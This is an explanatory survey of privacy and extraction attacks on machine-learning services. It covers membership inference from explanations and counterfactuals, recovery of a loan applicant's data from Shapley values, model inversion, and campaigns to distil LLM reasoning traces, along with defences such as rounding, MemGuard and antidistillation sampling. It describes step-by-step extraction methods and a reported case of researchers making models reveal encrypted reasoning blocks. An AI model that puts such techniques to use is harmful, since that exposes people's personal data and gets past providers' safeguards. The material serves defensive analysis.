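The variance test has the same weakness as a simple test on confidence scores, because a record can have a low variance just by being easy. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, corrected for this by applying the likelihood-ratio method to explanations instead of scores. They fine-tuned pre-trained image models and tried to identify the pictures used for fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, with explanations that multiply each pixel by its gradient, the attacks did as follows:

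| Attack | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on the variance | 1.1% |
| Likelihood ratio on the variance | 12.0% |
| Likelihood ratio on the sum of absolute values | 15.6% |
| Likelihood ratio on the model's loss | 9.5% |

Guessing would find 1%, so the original threshold was practically useless for identifying anyone with confidence. The best explanation attack beat the loss attack and didn't need the picture's true class. But the loss attack used the raw loss, not the logit that Carlini, Chien and colleagues recommend, which may have weakened it. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker with both the explanation and the score does better than one with only the score, so their results don't measure how much the explanation leaks beyond the score.

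Success varied a lot with the data and the type of explanation. The attack on absolute values found 31% of members on a set of food pictures, but only 2.7% on traffic signs. With a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, it found 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on traffic signs.

### Explanations that contain training records

Some services explain an answer by returning the training examples that influenced it most. Every returned record was in the training data, so an attacker doesn't need to infer membership. If a hospital explained one patient's diagnosis this way, it would show that patient other people's scans.

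An attacker can also use these explanations to collect records in bulk. *Taming the Triangle* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes two algorithms that use them to reconstruct part of a training set. The explanations form a network in which each training record links to the records that explain it. An attacker who submits a returned record as a new query can get further records, and can repeat this until no new ones come back.

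A company may instead publish a simple model that imitates a complicated model as a whole. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Naretto and others in which such a model leaked more about which records were in the training data than the original did. Once the company has released the simple model, limits on queries no longer help.

### Distance to a counterfactual

A lender that hides its probabilities but offers recourse still gives attackers a substitute for the confidence score, which is the distance from a record to its counterfactual. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explanations Leak* that training records often lie farther from the decision boundary, so an attacker can label a record a member if its counterfactual is far enough away. In the loan model, the straight-line distance to the boundary is the absolute value of z divided by 3.74, the length of the weight vector.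 The refused applicant, with z = −0.4, is 0.11 from the boundary. An applicant with z = −3, whose approval probability is about 0.05, is 0.80 away.

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel tested this in 2023 with one recourse request per record, and also combined the distance with the likelihood-ratio method. Oksuz and colleagues report that the likelihood-ratio attack found 5.13% of members at a 1% false-positive rate on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, with a recourse method called CCHVAE. A random member scored higher than a random non-member 67.9% of the time. On census and diabetes data, results for several combinations of model and recourse method were close to random guessing.

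Even the HELOC result is weak evidence about any one person unless the attacker already suspects membership. A flagged record would be a member about 84% of the time if half the candidates were members, but only about 5% if 1 in 100 were.

Ezzeddine and colleagues let the attacker train shadow models on counterfactuals as well as predictions. One target was a network that used brainwave readings to tell whether a person's eyes were open. Oksuz and colleagues report that counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy against it from 58% to 77%. This is a large gain, but average accuracy doesn't show how many people the attacker could identify with confidence. The developers built the counterfactual tool from the model's training data, so some of the gain may have come from traces of those records rather than from distances.

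### Altering the pixels that an explanation marks

Liu and others (2024) used explanations to decide how to test a picture for membership:

1. Use the explanation to rank the parts of the picture by importance.
2. Alter the most or least important parts and query the model with the altered pictures.
3. Record how its confidence falls as the changes grow.
4. Use a trained classifier to decide whether the fall looks more like that of a member or a non-member.

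In a typical test on CIFAR-100, the attack found between 2.2% and 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, depending on which of seven explanation methods it used. A random member scored higher than a random non-member at least 91.5% of the time.

Liu and others also tried an ablation, a version of the attack with one component removed. It divided the picture into segments and altered them without consulting an explanation, and it still did much better than older attacks. Much of the improvement therefore came from querying several altered copies of the same picture, which an attacker can do whether or not the service provides explanations. The similar results across seven very different explanation methods fit this reading.

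### Which explanations leak the most?

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, compared 15 explanation methods on three sets of pictures. Their attacker sees only the explanation, without the label or the confidence score. It trains one shadow model, collects explanations for pictures that model did and didn't train on, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. These are some of the results with each method's default settings:

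| Explanation method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors (parts of the picture that are enough to fix the answer) | 45.4% | 43.3% | 80.8% |
| Deconvolution (a variant of the saliency map) | 16.1% | 48.5% | 5.8% |
| Saliency map | 5.2% | 18.8% | 5.8% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 11.8% | 28.8% |
| Occlusion (the change in score when a patch is covered) | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

*Share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate.*

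Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that three properties of an explanation predict leakage:

- Sparsity, when a few features get most of the credit and the rest get almost none.
- Outliers, when some gradient values are extreme enough to stand out.
- Sensitivity, when a tiny change to the input changes the explanation a lot.

They inferred this largely from how leakage changed as they adjusted each method's settings. They also describe gradient-based methods as the most vulnerable, but Anchors, which doesn't use gradients, leaked the most on two of the three data sets. Sparsity seems to explain that result better, since an anchor marks only a few patches. The ranking also changes with the data. SHAP leaked less than saliency maps on CIFAR-100 but about five times as much on traffic signs, so a provider can't rely on a fixed list of safe methods.

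The paper's own test gives little support to its claim that leakage rises strongly with overfitting. When the researchers raised the CIFAR-100 model's test accuracy from 45% to 80%, leakage hardly changed for six of the seven explanation methods. It fell from 18.0% to 6.1% for the seventh, Grad-CAM++, which highlights image regions using the network's internal features.

The percentages are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary attacker would achieve. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack with 20 random seeds and kept the best result. In the CIFAR tests, their attacker also had 10,000 of the target's 50,000 training pictures. When the attacker had different pictures, the result for LIME on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, although leakage from some other methods rose slightly.

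A bigger concern is that the attack learned from non-members that came from a different source than the members. When both came from the same source, it found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.1% for guessing. It is unclear from the paper whether the non-members in the final test also came from a different source. If they did, the attack may have succeeded partly by telling two kinds of picture apart, a flaw that also inflated results for language models.

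### Recovering an applicant's data from Shapley values

For the person whose case the model explains, the attacker wants the contents of the record. Suppose an outsider has found the refused applicant's SHAP values (also called Shapley values) of −0.2, −0.3 and −0.2, but doesn't know the bank's weights or averages. As when copying the model, two explanations are enough to find the weights. The outsider asks the bank to explain one application with every feature at 0 and one with every feature at 1. Subtracting the all-zero value from the applicant's value and dividing by the weight then gives each feature:

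| Feature | SHAP, all zeros | SHAP, all ones | Weight (difference) | Applicant's SHAP value | Recovered feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.2 | 0.8 | 2 | −0.2 | (−0.2 + 1.2) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Debt | 0.9 | −2.1 | −3 | −0.3 | (−0.3 − 0.9) / −3 = 0.4 |
| Years in job | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | (−0.2 + 0.5) / 1 = 0.3 |

These are the applicant's exact details. The attacker can recover all three unknown features because the explanation gives a separate equation for each. The probability of 0.40 alone would not have been enough, since it gives only one equation for all three. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi proved more generally that an attacker can reconstruct the input to a linear regression without any error when the output comes with exact Shapley values.

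Commercial services usually return approximate Shapley values for models that aren't linear, so an attacker has to estimate how those values relate to the input features. Luo and others did this in 2022 with services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Their attacker submits many inputs, learns how the explanations change with the features, and uses this to infer another customer's features from that customer's explanation. They tested attackers with and without background data on the population. The attack worked on neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, and neural networks were generally the most vulnerable.

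Features that mattered more to the model were easier to recover. This may be because the attacker divides each Shapley value by the feature's weight, so a larger weight shrinks any error. In the loan model, if each Shapley value is off by 0.03, the estimate of debt, which has a weight of 3, is off by 0.01, while the estimate of years in job, which has a weight of 1, is off by 0.03. A feature with no weight always has a Shapley value of zero, so the attacker can't recover its value from the explanation.

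This attack depends on a leaked explanation, so query limits can slow only the stage in which the attacker learns how explanations change with the features.

### Inferring race or sex

An explanation can also reveal a personal characteristic that the model doesn't use. Duddu and Boutet demonstrated this with an attacker who has explanations for people whose race or sex is known. The attacker trains a classifier to predict the characteristic from the explanation, then applies it to someone else's explanation. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) note that the attacker must also know roughly how the training data is distributed.

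The attack still worked when the developers left the sensitive attribute out of the model's data, because other features were correlated with it. Suppose that women in the bank's area have usually spent fewer years in their current job than men. The loan model has no feature for sex, but an attacker who sees a strongly negative Shapley value for years in job could infer that the applicant is more likely to be a woman.

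In tests on four data sets and four kinds of model, explanations alone gave better guesses than predictions alone. One reason may be that a prediction combines all the features into a single number, while an explanation gives each feature its own number. For example, a second applicant with income 0.4, debt 0.3 and years in job 0.2 has the same probability as the refused applicant, 0.40, but their Shapley values are −0.4, 0 and −0.3, which may lead to a different guess about their group. Adding the prediction to the explanation didn't consistently improve the guesses and sometimes made them worse.

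The practical danger depends on how much the attacker learns beyond what they could already guess. If 80% of a bank's applicants are men, someone who always guesses "man" is right 80% of the time. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to compare attribute inference with such simple guesses.

### Reconstructing a picture from a saliency map

A saliency map of a face often shows the position and size of the eyes, nose and mouth, while the confidence scores for the same picture do not. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao et al., 2021) uses this information to reconstruct pictures. The attacker first sends similar pictures to the service and trains a second network to turn the predictions and explanations back into the originals. The attacker then gives this network another person's leaked prediction and explanation to reconstruct that person's picture.

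Explanations improved reconstruction compared with predictions alone. According to Oksuz and colleagues, a second network that preserved the explanation map's two-dimensional layout did better than one that flattened it into a list of numbers. Separate maps for several classes increased the risk further, because each adds detail about a different part of the picture. A correct background can raise the usual similarity scores as much as a recognisable face, so these scores don't show how often a stranger could identify the person.

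Some maps reveal the picture more directly. One type multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. If a service returned both this map and the plain gradient, with exact signed values, anyone could divide the map by the gradient and recover every pixel whose gradient isn't zero.

Switching explanations off makes this attack harder but doesn't stop it. Zhao et al. trained a substitute model that produces explanations and used it to estimate an explanation from the target's prediction. The estimated explanation still improved the reconstruction.

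### Why private training doesn't protect the person being explained

Differentially private training is the right kind of protection for the people in the training data. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their models this way, with ε between 0.5 and 8, their strongest membership attack did little or no better than guessing.

The model processes the refused applicant's record only after training. If the bank retrained the loan model with strong differential privacy and got slightly different weights, an outsider could learn the new weights from two new queries and recover the applicant's income, debt and years in job exactly as before. The attack would also work if the bank had trained the model entirely on records of invented people.

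Changes to training can still affect an attack indirectly, for example by making a model rely less on a feature correlated with sex. Allana and colleagues tested synthetic training data, differentially private training and noise added to explanations against Duddu and Boutet's attack, and the best result reduced the risk by about half. But the guarantee of differentially private training doesn't cover the person whose decision is being explained, so the bank would have to measure any such benefit separately for each model and attack.

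A comparable guarantee for the applicant would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of an explanation, because the explanation would have to stay nearly the same whatever the applicant's income and debt were. The applicant couldn't learn from it why the bank refused them. Applicants already know their own income and debt, so the harm comes from other people seeing the explanation. This makes it especially important for applicants that the bank controls who can read stored explanations.

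## Can a language model's reasoning be shown without being copied?

Some language models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is the closest thing these models have to a built-in explanation. Suppose a customer asks what an £80 coat costs after a 25% discount and 20% tax, and the model answers £66 instead of £72. The number alone doesn't reveal the mistake, but a trace with the steps "80 − 25 = 55" and "55 × 1.2 = 66" shows that the model took off £25 instead of 25%.

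Correct steps are also useful to a rival, because a model trained on them can learn a method that works for any price, while a model trained on the answer "£72" learns only the price of one coat. OpenAI explains in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) that traces are especially valuable as training data because they can contain information the final answer leaves out.

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) measured how much a student model gains from the working in another model's answers. A 7-billion-parameter student was trained on a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The student got 67.8% of a set of competition maths problems right when trained on the full answers, but only 31.4% when Jiang removed the working and left the final answers. Its programming score did not fall, presumably because a finished program already contains the method.

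The prompts and training settings were the same in both cases, so the comparison is a clean measure of marginal leakage. But Jiang had switched off the larger model's separate reasoning mode, so the missing text was the worked solution that a user would normally read, not a hidden reasoning trace. The student was also already a capable model, and training on bare answers may have taught it to stop writing out its steps, which would lower its score even if it had lost no knowledge.

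### Summaries and encrypted blocks

OpenAI has hidden the full traces of its reasoning models since it introduced them in 2024. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now return a summary of the reasoning along with the complete final answer.

A model may still need its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's software in an encrypted block, which the software sends back with each later request. The customer stores the reasoning but can't read it, and OpenAI doesn't have to keep a copy.

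In early July 2026, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning traces from all three companies' models. They got the models to reveal the contents of the encrypted blocks without breaking the encryption. After the researchers reported the flaw to the companies, the same attacks no longer worked.

Encrypted blocks can also put personal data at risk, because a trace may repeat details from a user's documents or a service's hidden instructions. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI fixed a flaw that could let someone who already had another user's block recover its contents. This replay attack does not involve the model's training data, so differentially private training would not prevent it. Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries stop models from leaking memorised passwords and API keys, so companies have a privacy reason as well as a commercial one to hide full traces.

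### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries |
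| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

The exchanges total over 16 million. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. But about four-fifths of the exchanges came from MiniMax, which Anthropic says was targeting coding and tool use. Hiding the traces protects these skills less, because much of what a rival wants is in the code and the actions themselves.

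Anthropic based its accusations on internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce said similar accusations by US agencies lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

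OpenAI described a smaller campaign aimed at hidden reasoning. It began on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity from more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether a single actor was behind all of it. It also said the attempts did not necessarily succeed, so the number of requests doesn't measure how much reasoning anyone obtained.

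### How well do the new safeguards work?

Both companies responded by restricting where an encrypted trace can be used, training classifiers to spot extraction attempts, and looking for groups of accounts that work together.

Anthropic claimed on 12 October to have early evidence that its measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, in The Straits Times, reports that this figure is based on distillers now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that no independent auditor has confirmed this. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and the figure doesn't show whether the attackers moved to other providers.

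OpenAI tested its safeguards with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. On average, the attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the average success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

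A copier needs many traces rather than any particular one, so even an imperfect barrier helps. If each request counted as one attempt, 16,000 requests would yield about 8,640 traces at a success rate of 54%, but only 32 at 0.2%. An attacker would probably switch to whichever route works better, though. At that route's 0.9% success rate, the same requests would yield 144 traces, so the best available attack became 60 times less productive rather than 270 times. OpenAI also ran these attacks on its own models, and a real attacker may find a route that the tests didn't include.

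### Do exact traces make a better copy?

OpenAI also tested how much hidden traces would help a copier who already has everything that ordinary users see. It trained two versions of one pretrained student model on another model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained on the exact reasoning traces, and the other on the final answers, tool use and summaries of the reasoning.

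After this first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. OKdiario reports in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* that the student trained on summaries then did better at every inference budget tested (the computing power allowed for answering) except the largest, where the student with exact traces was ahead.

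OpenAI concludes that protecting traces may limit the spread of cyberattack skills. The experiment supports this for a copier who stops after fine-tuning or has the largest budget. It also suggests that summaries and answers already provide much of what a copier needs.

Javaheri and colleagues found the same thing in mathematics. They used summaries and final answers to reconstruct rough reasoning traces, trained small student models on them, and compared these with students trained on full traces. The students trained on rough traces did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap. The result was similar in a test with open models and in tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

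Reinforcement learning can close the gap because it needs only occasional successes to build on. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the student's chance p of solving a problem on each try is 0.001, and it gets 16 tries. It has a 1.6% chance of finding a correct solution, so there is usually no correct solution to reinforce. If training on rough traces raises p to 0.05, the chance is 56%. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, distillation generally raised accuracy less than reinforcement learning did, but it increased the share of problems a model could solve within many tries. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy.

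The student models in these tests had at most 3 billion parameters and worked only on maths. Companies that build competing products train far larger models, and exact traces might be more useful to them on long tasks. OpenAI's result at the largest budget is weak evidence of this.

### Altering the answers

A provider can also leave the reasoning visible and try to make it bad training material. Jiang tested nine defences on maths, programming and conversation. Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, and only on maths. Even with the heaviest paraphrasing, a student model trained on the outputs scored 69.4% on maths, slightly above the 67.8% without any defence. Replacing 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, which no provider could do to paying customers, lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but hardly affected maths or programming.

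Jiang's copier trained on every output it received, and a more selective one could do better. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) let the copier give more weight to the most useful examples. On two sets of maths problems, it recovered substantially more ability from defended outputs than the usual tests suggest. Defences that require heavy computation also lost much of their apparent advantage over a lighter one that combines the model with a stand-in for the copier during text generation.

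A better-known defence, antidistillation sampling, changes the model's word choices to try to harm any student model trained on them. Javaheri and colleagues tried three strengths, which lowered the original model's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The students did worse after distillation, but reinforcement learning almost erased the damage from the two weaker settings. The damage lasted at the strongest setting, mainly because the original model's answers had become so bad.

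They argue that no change to individual answers can solve the problem, because a researcher and a copier may ask for the same proof and both need all of its steps. They see more promise in detecting patterns across many requests. Copiers make this difficult by spreading their requests over many accounts. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and now says it sometimes bans such accounts less than two hours after an operation begins.

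### What do users and researchers lose?

O'Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. Without it, a faulty process can run longer before anyone notices. He offers no measurements, and a good summary might preserve many of these warnings. But in the coat example, a summary such as "applied the discount, then added tax" would hide the mistake.

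The safeguards also affect honest customers. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a business sending 100,000 legitimate requests could have up to 100 blocked. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, and that some customers had to adapt their software to the new limits on traces.

Outside researchers have trouble checking whether a summary is accurate, or whether hiding the trace protects anything. Javaheri and colleagues needed full traces for their comparison, and got them from Claude and GPT-5 mini through a variant of the flaw that the companies were fixing. Google had already fixed it, so the researchers could not make the same comparison for Gemini. Researchers can study open models instead, but the results may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

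### Does a trace show how the model reached its answer?

A trace is useful for oversight only if it reflects what the model did. The model may compute part of an answer without writing it down, or write a justification for an answer it reached another way. In the coat example, it might take "£72" from a similar question and then add the correct steps.

Indirect evidence comes from tests of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning traces. OpenAI researchers gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as leaving no spaces between words. The Decoder reports that models were far worse at following such instructions in their reasoning than in their final answers. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced this control further, and in one 7-billion-parameter model it fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone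 was monitoring them raised their control by no more than four percentage points.

This suggests that current models would find it hard to disguise their reasoning on purpose. It doesn't show that the written steps are complete, or that they caused the answer. A more direct test would be to put a misleading hint in the question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the written steps mention it.

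An inaccurate trace is a bigger problem for someone supervising a model than for someone copying it, because only the supervisor needs the steps that the model really used. Steps that lead to right answers are enough for copying. The rough traces that Javaheri and colleagues reconstructed did not have to match the hidden ones to be good training material.

### The companies' interests

OpenAI and Anthropic present their restrictions mainly as a safety measure, since a copy may have the original's skills in hacking or biology without its safeguards. That is a real concern, but both companies also gain if competitors can't learn from their models. In 2024, OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding traces, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning, as PC Gamer noted in *'Please halt this activity'*. In its February post, Anthropic also used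 the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

Critics have questioned both the complaints and the size of the threat. When Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Gemini, The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* treated AI companies' complaints about data theft as ironic. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* discusses how much performance Chinese companies gain from American models. Counts of accounts and requests don't measure that gain, only how hard someone tried to copy a model.

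Some restrictions go beyond preventing distillation. In June 2026, Willison (2026) highlighted a statement by Anthropic about safeguards against using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. Anthropic said users can see when it intervenes against distillation, but these other safeguards would make the model less effective without telling users. It expected the undisclosed safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A customer affected by mistake would have no message to appeal against and could not check a full reasoning trace for the cause of the worse answers.

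## What do rounding, truncation and noise on scores prevent?

A provider can reduce leakage by returning less detailed scores, adding noise to them, or changing how it trains the model. Coarser scores make simple models harder to copy, but rarely hard enough to stop an attacker. They also protect the people in the training data less than one might expect, because the predicted labels reveal much of the same information.

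### Rounding the loan model's scores

Suppose the bank rounds its approval probabilities, and the competitor sends the same four inputs as before:

| Input | Exact score | Two decimals | Parameter recovered | One decimal | Parameter recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.3775 | 0.38 | b = −0.49 | 0.4 | b = −0.41 |
| Income 1 | 0.8176 | 0.82 | w₁ = 2.01 | 0.8 | w₁ = 1.79 |
| Debt 1 | 0.0293 | 0.03 | w₂ = −2.99 | 0.0 | undetermined |
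| Years in job 1 | 0.6225 | 0.62 | w₃ = 0.98 | 0.6 | w₃ = 0.81 |

Rounding scores to two decimals hardly hinders the competitor. Rounding to one decimal turns a score of 0.03 into 0, which has no finite logit, so the competitor learns only that debt counts heavily against an applicant.

Choosing better inputs avoids this. If income and debt are both 1, the true probability is 0.18 and the bank returns 0.2, a logit of −1.39. Income alone gave a logit of 1.39, so the debt weight is about −2.77.

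With more queries, the competitor can remove almost all of the error. The returned score changes from 0.4 to 0.5 where the true probability is 0.45, a logit of −0.20. By repeatedly halving the gap between two incomes, the competitor finds that this happens at an income of 0.150. The change from 0.7 to 0.8, at a logit of 1.10, happens at an income of 0.799. The logit rises by 1.30 while income rises by 0.65, so the weight on income is 2. The competitor then needs only one such point for each of the other features. Ten halvings locate a point to within 0.001, so about 40 queries are enough to recover all four parameters to within about 1%.

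If the bank returns only "approved" or "refused", the competitor can find only the points where the probability is 0.5. Those points are enough to copy every decision but not the probabilities.

### Rounding and label-only answers in experiments

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their equation-solving attack on models with more than two classes, rounding the probabilities to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, and BigML already returned only five. Rounding to two or three made the copied models worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

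Rounding worked better on some decision trees, because the attacker uses the exact score to tell one leaf from another. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees. On two others, including the tree of tax patterns, rounding weakened the attack only when it left two decimals. For trees that predict a number, rounding the confidence had no effect, since the prediction itself identified the leaf.

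They also tested attackers who see only labels. One method, from earlier work by Lowd and Meek, searches along straight lines for points on the decision boundary of a linear model. Another, adaptive retraining, works in rounds:

1. Send some random inputs and train a copy on the labels.
2. Find inputs that the copy is least sure about, which lie near its own decision boundary.
3. Send those inputs to the original, add the answers to the training data and retrain the copy.

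The attacks on labels alone gave these results. The costs again assume Google's minimum price at the time:

| Model | Average queries | Agreement with the original | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 827 | Over 99% | $0.41 |
| Logistic regression with more classes | 26,000 | Over 99.9% | $13 |
| Small neural network | 108,200 | 99.2% | $54 |

Removing the scores multiplied the cost of copying these models by roughly 20 to 100. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying the neural networks without scores would be cheaper than paying for predictions. But a cost of $54 would hardly deter someone trying to get past a fraud filter.

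### Do coarser scores hide who was in the training data?

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, the paper that introduced shadow models, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tried several defences against their own attack. They used two classifiers with 100 classes each, one for shopping records and one for hospital stays:

| What the service returns | Attack accuracy, shopping | Attack accuracy, hospital |
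|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| Top three classes with probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| Top class with its probability | 89% | 82% |
| All probabilities, three decimals | 92% | 83% |
| All probabilities, one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Label only | 66% | 73% |

Truncating and rounding scores did almost nothing to stop the membership inference attack. Even when the models returned only labels, the attack was more accurate than guessing (50%), because the models made more mistakes on new records than on training records.

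An attacker can exploit this with a single query by calling a record a member if the model labels it correctly. Researchers call this the gap attack. If half the candidates are members, its accuracy is:

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

Suppose a model correctly labels 100% of its training records and 66% of new ones. An attacker who guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the model labels it correctly will be right 67% of the time, given equal numbers of training and new records. No defence that leaves the predicted labels unchanged can affect this accuracy.

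### Measuring confidence from labels

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues improved considerably on the gap attack by measuring how much a record can be changed before the model's label for it changes. That amount tends to be larger for training records than for other records. Like the distance to a counterfactual, it can replace the confidence score when a service withholds it.

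They measured this resistance to change in three ways:

- Shift or rotate a picture slightly and count how often the label stays the same.
- Add random noise many times and count how often the label stays the same.
- Start from an input with a different label and move along the boundary towards the record, to find the shortest distance.

On CIFAR-100, the distance attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the attack on full probabilities and 83.5% for the gap attack. On CIFAR-10, the distance attack matched the attack on scores with about 2,500 queries per picture, at a cost of roughly $0.25. With fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks still beat the gap attack by 4 percentage points. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that query limits would help, since an attacker can open several accounts.

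These results measure average accuracy on models that overfit badly because they were trained on small data sets. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a one-shot label-only attack, notes that earlier label-only attacks generally need many queries and find few members at low false-positive rates. Withholding scores may therefore protect individuals better than the average accuracies suggest, at least against these older attacks.

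### MemGuard

Some defences keep the full list of probabilities but change the numbers to mislead the attacker. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, took advantage of the fact that many membership attacks use a classifier to read the scores, and that small, carefully chosen changes to an input can fool a classifier. MemGuard works in two phases:

1. The provider trains its own membership classifier as a stand-in for the attacker's. For each answer, it looks for a small change to the probabilities that would make this classifier guess at random. The top class must stay the same and the probabilities must still sum to 1.
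2. It applies the change with a certain probability, chosen so that the average distortion stays within a set budget.

MemGuard doesn't require the provider to retrain the model, and users who read only the label see no change. Jia and colleagues report that it reduced attack accuracy more than earlier defences did for the same average distortion of the scores. They also considered attackers who trained their classifier to resist the added noise.

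But an attacker can ignore the probabilities and use the label, which MemGuard deliberately preserves. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a strong version that could change the probabilities in any way as long as the label stayed the same:

| Data | Gap attack | Attack on scores, no defence | Attack on scores, MemGuard | Attack on labels, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
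| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

The label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record and was just as successful with MemGuard as without it. The 50% figures should have raised doubts about the attack on scores, because an attacker who sees the scores also sees the label, so a competent attack can't do worse than the gap attack. The attack on scores had been trained on shadow models without MemGuard and relied on high scores that MemGuard had removed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the gap attack as a routine check. If an attack on a defended model does worse than the gap attack, it is probably too weak to test the defence.

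### Misleading scores against copying

Other providers might distort scores to spoil them as training data. Lee, Edwards and colleagues proposed an early method in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018). It subtracts the following amount from each probability p, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

β × (1 / (1 + exp(−γ × ln(p/(1−p)))) − 1/2)

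The provider chooses β and γ to control how much the formula changes the scores. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the husky classifier's scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27. Husky still has the highest score, but it is much lower than before, and fox now looks almost as likely as wolf. The formula can also return the same score for two different true scores, so an attacker can't simply reverse it.

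Lee and colleagues wanted to force attackers to discard the probabilities and rely on labels. On handwritten digits, a copy trained on undistorted probabilities agreed with the original on 97% of inputs after the attacker had used 300 pictures, while one trained on labels reached only 96% with 19,200. In the 2026 comparisons with 25,000 or more queries, however, probabilities gave no better copies than labels, so forcing an attacker to use labels would not have helped those providers.

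Researchers have since developed more targeted distortions. Wang and colleagues describe prediction poisoning as a way to push a copy's training in the wrong direction while limiting the harm to ordinary users. Ullah and Khojasteh list it alongside ModelGuard, another defence that alters the returned probabilities, and say that all such methods have made the output less useful. They also say that when a defence applies a fixed transformation, an attacker can train a model to undo it, as an attack called D-DAE does.

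Their own defence, ADS-C, adapts antidistillation sampling to classifiers:

1. The provider trains a small network as a stand-in for the copier's.
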